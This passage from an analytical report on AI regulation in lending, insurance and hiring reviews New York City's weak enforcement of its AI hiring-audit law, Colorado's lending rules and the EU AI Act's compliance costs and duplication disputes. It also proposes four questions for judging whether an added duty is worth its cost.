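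The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

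The Comptroller's result complicates the calculation above, because a second reviewer of the same file can find much more if the first was careless or lacked expertise. However, the 17 findings were possible breaches of the audit law, and neither reviewer tested whether the tools discriminated.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers also reacted by avoiding the software, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the replacement hiring process was, and employers don't have to audit human recruiters.

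New York's problems carry over most directly to Colorado. A lender there also has to judge whether its technology influences a decision enough for the law to apply, and the attorney general will depend heavily on complaints. The maximum penalty is higher, at $20,000 a violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but firms will usually get time to fix a problem first. Lenders will probably comply better than New York's employers did, since they already send refusal notices and examiners visit them. Colorado's law doesn't require a bias audit, though, so even full compliance would produce no figures on discrimination.

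The AI Act avoids some of these weaknesses, because a lender can't escape it by giving the score less weight, and the authority can demand the data behind the bank's figures. But lenders also lack information about ethnic origin, and the Act, like the New York law, sets no limit on the gap between groups. An authority that checks only whether a bank has filled in the right section of its file could do as poorly as the department did.

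Better evidence may come from New York, where the City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Cost and preparation

There is no reliable estimate of what the AI Act will cost a bank or an insurer. Firms won't know exactly what they have to do until the standards and guidelines are final. The available surveys measure preparation and opinion rather than cost.

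According to EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), 49% of 347 insurers in 25 countries had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. Insurers are therefore writing AI policies well before the high-risk duties begin, though the figure doesn't show whether the policies changed any model. The survey concerns generative AI, so it contains nothing on the cost of testing a pricing model. Several insurers called the complicated rules a significant obstacle, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*.

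Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 banking professionals. More than a third of institutions named model governance and validation as the main barrier to using AI more widely, well ahead of fairness and explainability. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so it has an interest in this result. If the result is right, American banks find their existing duties harder than the subjects that AI laws emphasise. Over 70% also said they were least prepared for regulatory reporting and for switching a model off, so the AI Act's requirement that somebody be able to stop the system may fill a gap at many banks.

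Much of the cost will be the same for a large lender and a small one, because a model needs the same documents however many people it scores. If the added duties take 1,000 hours a year at 40 euros an hour, they will cost 40,000 euros, or 5 euros a loan for the example bank, which makes 8,000 loans a year. At the earlier figures and a 5% default rate, an average loan earns 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 540 = 30 euros. A lender that makes 800 loans a year with its own model would pay 50 euros a loan and lose an average of 20 euros on each. It would have to buy its scores instead, raise its rates or stop lending.

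In the German study, only the largest banks adopted the model-based approach, because it was expensive to comply with. They then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks. Much of that advantage came from lower capital requirements, which the AI Act doesn't offer. Still, small lenders have reason to worry about a rule that costs no less for smaller firms.

### The dispute over duplication

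Industry associations accept that firms should control their models, but they object to proving the same thing twice. Insurance Europe's *Insurers welcome Digital Omnibus and call for clearer EU digital rules* (2026) describes a patchwork of laws on AI, data protection and cybersecurity that creates administrative work and takes resources away from improving services. In *Smart alignment of EU digital rules ahead of the Digital Omnibus*, the same association asked legislators to limit the AI rules so that they don't duplicate financial legislation. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, supports a single channel for reporting incidents, provided it replaces the existing ones. That condition is sensible, because an additional channel would add to firms' reporting work.

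AFME, the wholesale banks' association, made delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules its top priority in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July amendment granted the delay, and Clancy reported that banks were pleased in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). The delay gives firms time but leaves the duplicated duties in place.

Some supervisors side with the industry on older models. In a letter of 13 April 2026, EIOPA's chair asked the EU institutions to clarify the Act's definition of an AI system. The chair argued that insurers' generalised linear models, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) backed the letter, and the European Central Bank had made a similar request for banks' credit scoring a month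 earlier. Actuaries understand these models better than they understand gradient boosting, but an insurer that has used a model for forty years may never have compared its prices between ethnic groups.

Consumer and civil rights groups see the New York evidence as a reason for stronger duties. *Auditing the Audits*, two of whose researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommends that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would also have to keep old versions available, use a standard format and test for more kinds of bias. The reasoning is that only someone who can compare many decisions will notice a pattern. BEUC's request for automatic explanations and the National Consumer Law Center's defence of the American effects test come from the same concern.

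These groups have not fully answered the concern that publication can discourage honest reporting. New York's employers probably withheld bad results because anyone could use them in court. A lender that had to publish the gap between groups of applicants would have a similar reason to choose a measure that made the gap look small. Lenders might give more honest figures in confidential reports to an authority, with only a summary for the whole market published, but applicants would then have to trust the authority.

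The European Parliament leans towards the industry's position. It adopted *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions, according to its own summary. In the resolution, Parliament found existing law mainly sufficient and warned that further legislation would add complexity and uncertainty. It asked for practical guidance and an end to duplicated requirements, including reports on risk assessments, and criticised supervisors for interpreting the same rules differently. But it accepted that nobody had yet assessed the AI Act's practical effects, and that relying on existing law would require effective enforcement.

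The resolution's claim that existing law is sufficient is weakest on discrimination. The resolution lists discriminatory outcomes among the risks that financial firms already have to manage, but the ten laws it gives as examples cover matters such as capital, investment funds, payments and technology failures. They don't include the Consumer Credit Directive, which bans discrimination but doesn't require lenders to compare approval rates between groups.

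In March 2026 the European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*. It agreed that firms should not have to do the same work twice, and pointed to the AI Act's special clauses for financial institutions. But it argued that the two sets of rules have different aims, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights while financial services law protects financial stability. It promised further guidance on how they fit together.

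The Commission's distinction is right for model validation but too simple for lending as a whole. The existing rules mentioned in its reply include consumer protection rules, which exist to protect borrowers. The European Banking Authority also found that one pair of duties, on explanations, was identical, which shows that aims can coincide. *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, is more precise about where banks will have new work. It predicts that they will reuse many of their existing controls and need separate evidence mainly for bias testing and data governance.

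The commentator Lehtmets thinks insurers can meet many of the Act's requirements on governance, oversight and data quality by adjusting their existing procedures. If so, the industry overstates the burden of those duties, and there is little reason to expect much benefit from them either.

### Four questions about an added duty

A board or a supervisor doesn't have to settle the general dispute. It can take each duty separately and ask:

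1. Did it produce a finding that no earlier check would have produced?
2. Did a model or a decision change as a result?
3. Who outside the firm can see the result?
4. What did it cost?

The table applies the questions to three duties in the example group. The hours are assumptions, at 40 euros or dollars an hour.

| Question | Accuracy by group (AI Act) | Conformity assessment (AI Act) | Disclosure after a refusal (Colorado) |
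|---|---|---|---|
| New finding? | Yes, the model overstates group B's risk | Missing documents, few faults in the model | Wrong data from sources other than credit reports |
| Change? | If the bank recalibrates, about 100 fewer wrongful refusals a year | The file changes, the model rarely does | 5 loans a year |
| Who can see it? | Market surveillance authority, on request | Anyone told that the bank has signed; the authority can ask for the file | The applicant; the attorney general after a complaint |
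| Cost | 80 hours, 3,200 euros | 200 hours, 8,000 euros | 30 hours, $1,200 |

The accuracy check costs 32 euros for each wrongful refusal it prevents in the first year. The bank itself would gain only about 1,800 euros from the extra loans, so it would be unlikely to do the check for profit. The cost falls in later years because the code is already written. If the bank's validators already split their results by group, the finding isn't new, and the duty adds only a record that outsiders can request.

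The conformity assessment does worst. Its value depends largely on who carries it out. If the validators sign off their own report, they will probably miss whatever they missed before. A colleague from the lending department or internal audit who recalculates a few figures from the raw data might catch something new, so the same 200 hours would provide a real second check.

The figures for Colorado use the earlier example of 2,000 refusals, in which 60 people ask for a review and 20 of them get a loan. Suppose 15 of the 20 had errors in their credit reports. Federal law already lets people dispute those errors, so the bank should count only the other five, whose incomes, for example, a data broker had reported wrongly. At half an hour each, the 60 reviews cost $1,200, or $240 for each decision that only the new duty corrected. Counting all 20 would give $60 and make the duty look four times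 as efficient as it is.

A duty may produce no findings because it prevents problems. Developers who know that somebody will ask for accuracy by group may fix the model before launch, and the official check will then find nothing wrong. A board should therefore not abolish a check after one year without findings. It can look at whether the developers' early drafts have improved, or plant a fault and see whether the check catches it.

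Supervisors can ask the same questions about their own work. If BaFin's staff read 30 technical files and find only missing signatures, they might next recalculate one bank's figures from its loan records. In New York, nobody knew how little the department's reviews were finding until someone else repeated them.

### Collecting evidence before the duties begin

The exemption for older models may allow a comparison like the one Behn and colleagues made in Germany. From December 2027, some lenders will have a redesigned model subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, while others will still use an exempt one. An authority could compare how the two sets of models treat similar applicants.

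Lenders choose when to redesign their models, so a simple comparison could be wrong. Some may keep an old model because they expect bad test results, others because it works. The German study dealt with a similar problem by comparing estimates for the same firm at different banks. For consumer loans, an authority could look at people who applied in the same month to two lenders, one with an exempt model and one without, and see whether decisions on young or older applicants differ more at one than at the other. Credit bureaus often record such applications, though data-protection law would limit who could use the records. People who apply twice in a month may also be short of money, so the result might not hold for everyone.

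The comparison needs figures from before and after the start date. The example bank can start by recording, for every fault it finds in a model, which check found it, the date, and what the bank changed. The list will probably be short, and each entry takes a few minutes. A bank that starts the list only in 2028 can count the faults its new checks find, but it cannot tell whether its old checks were already finding the same kinds of faults.
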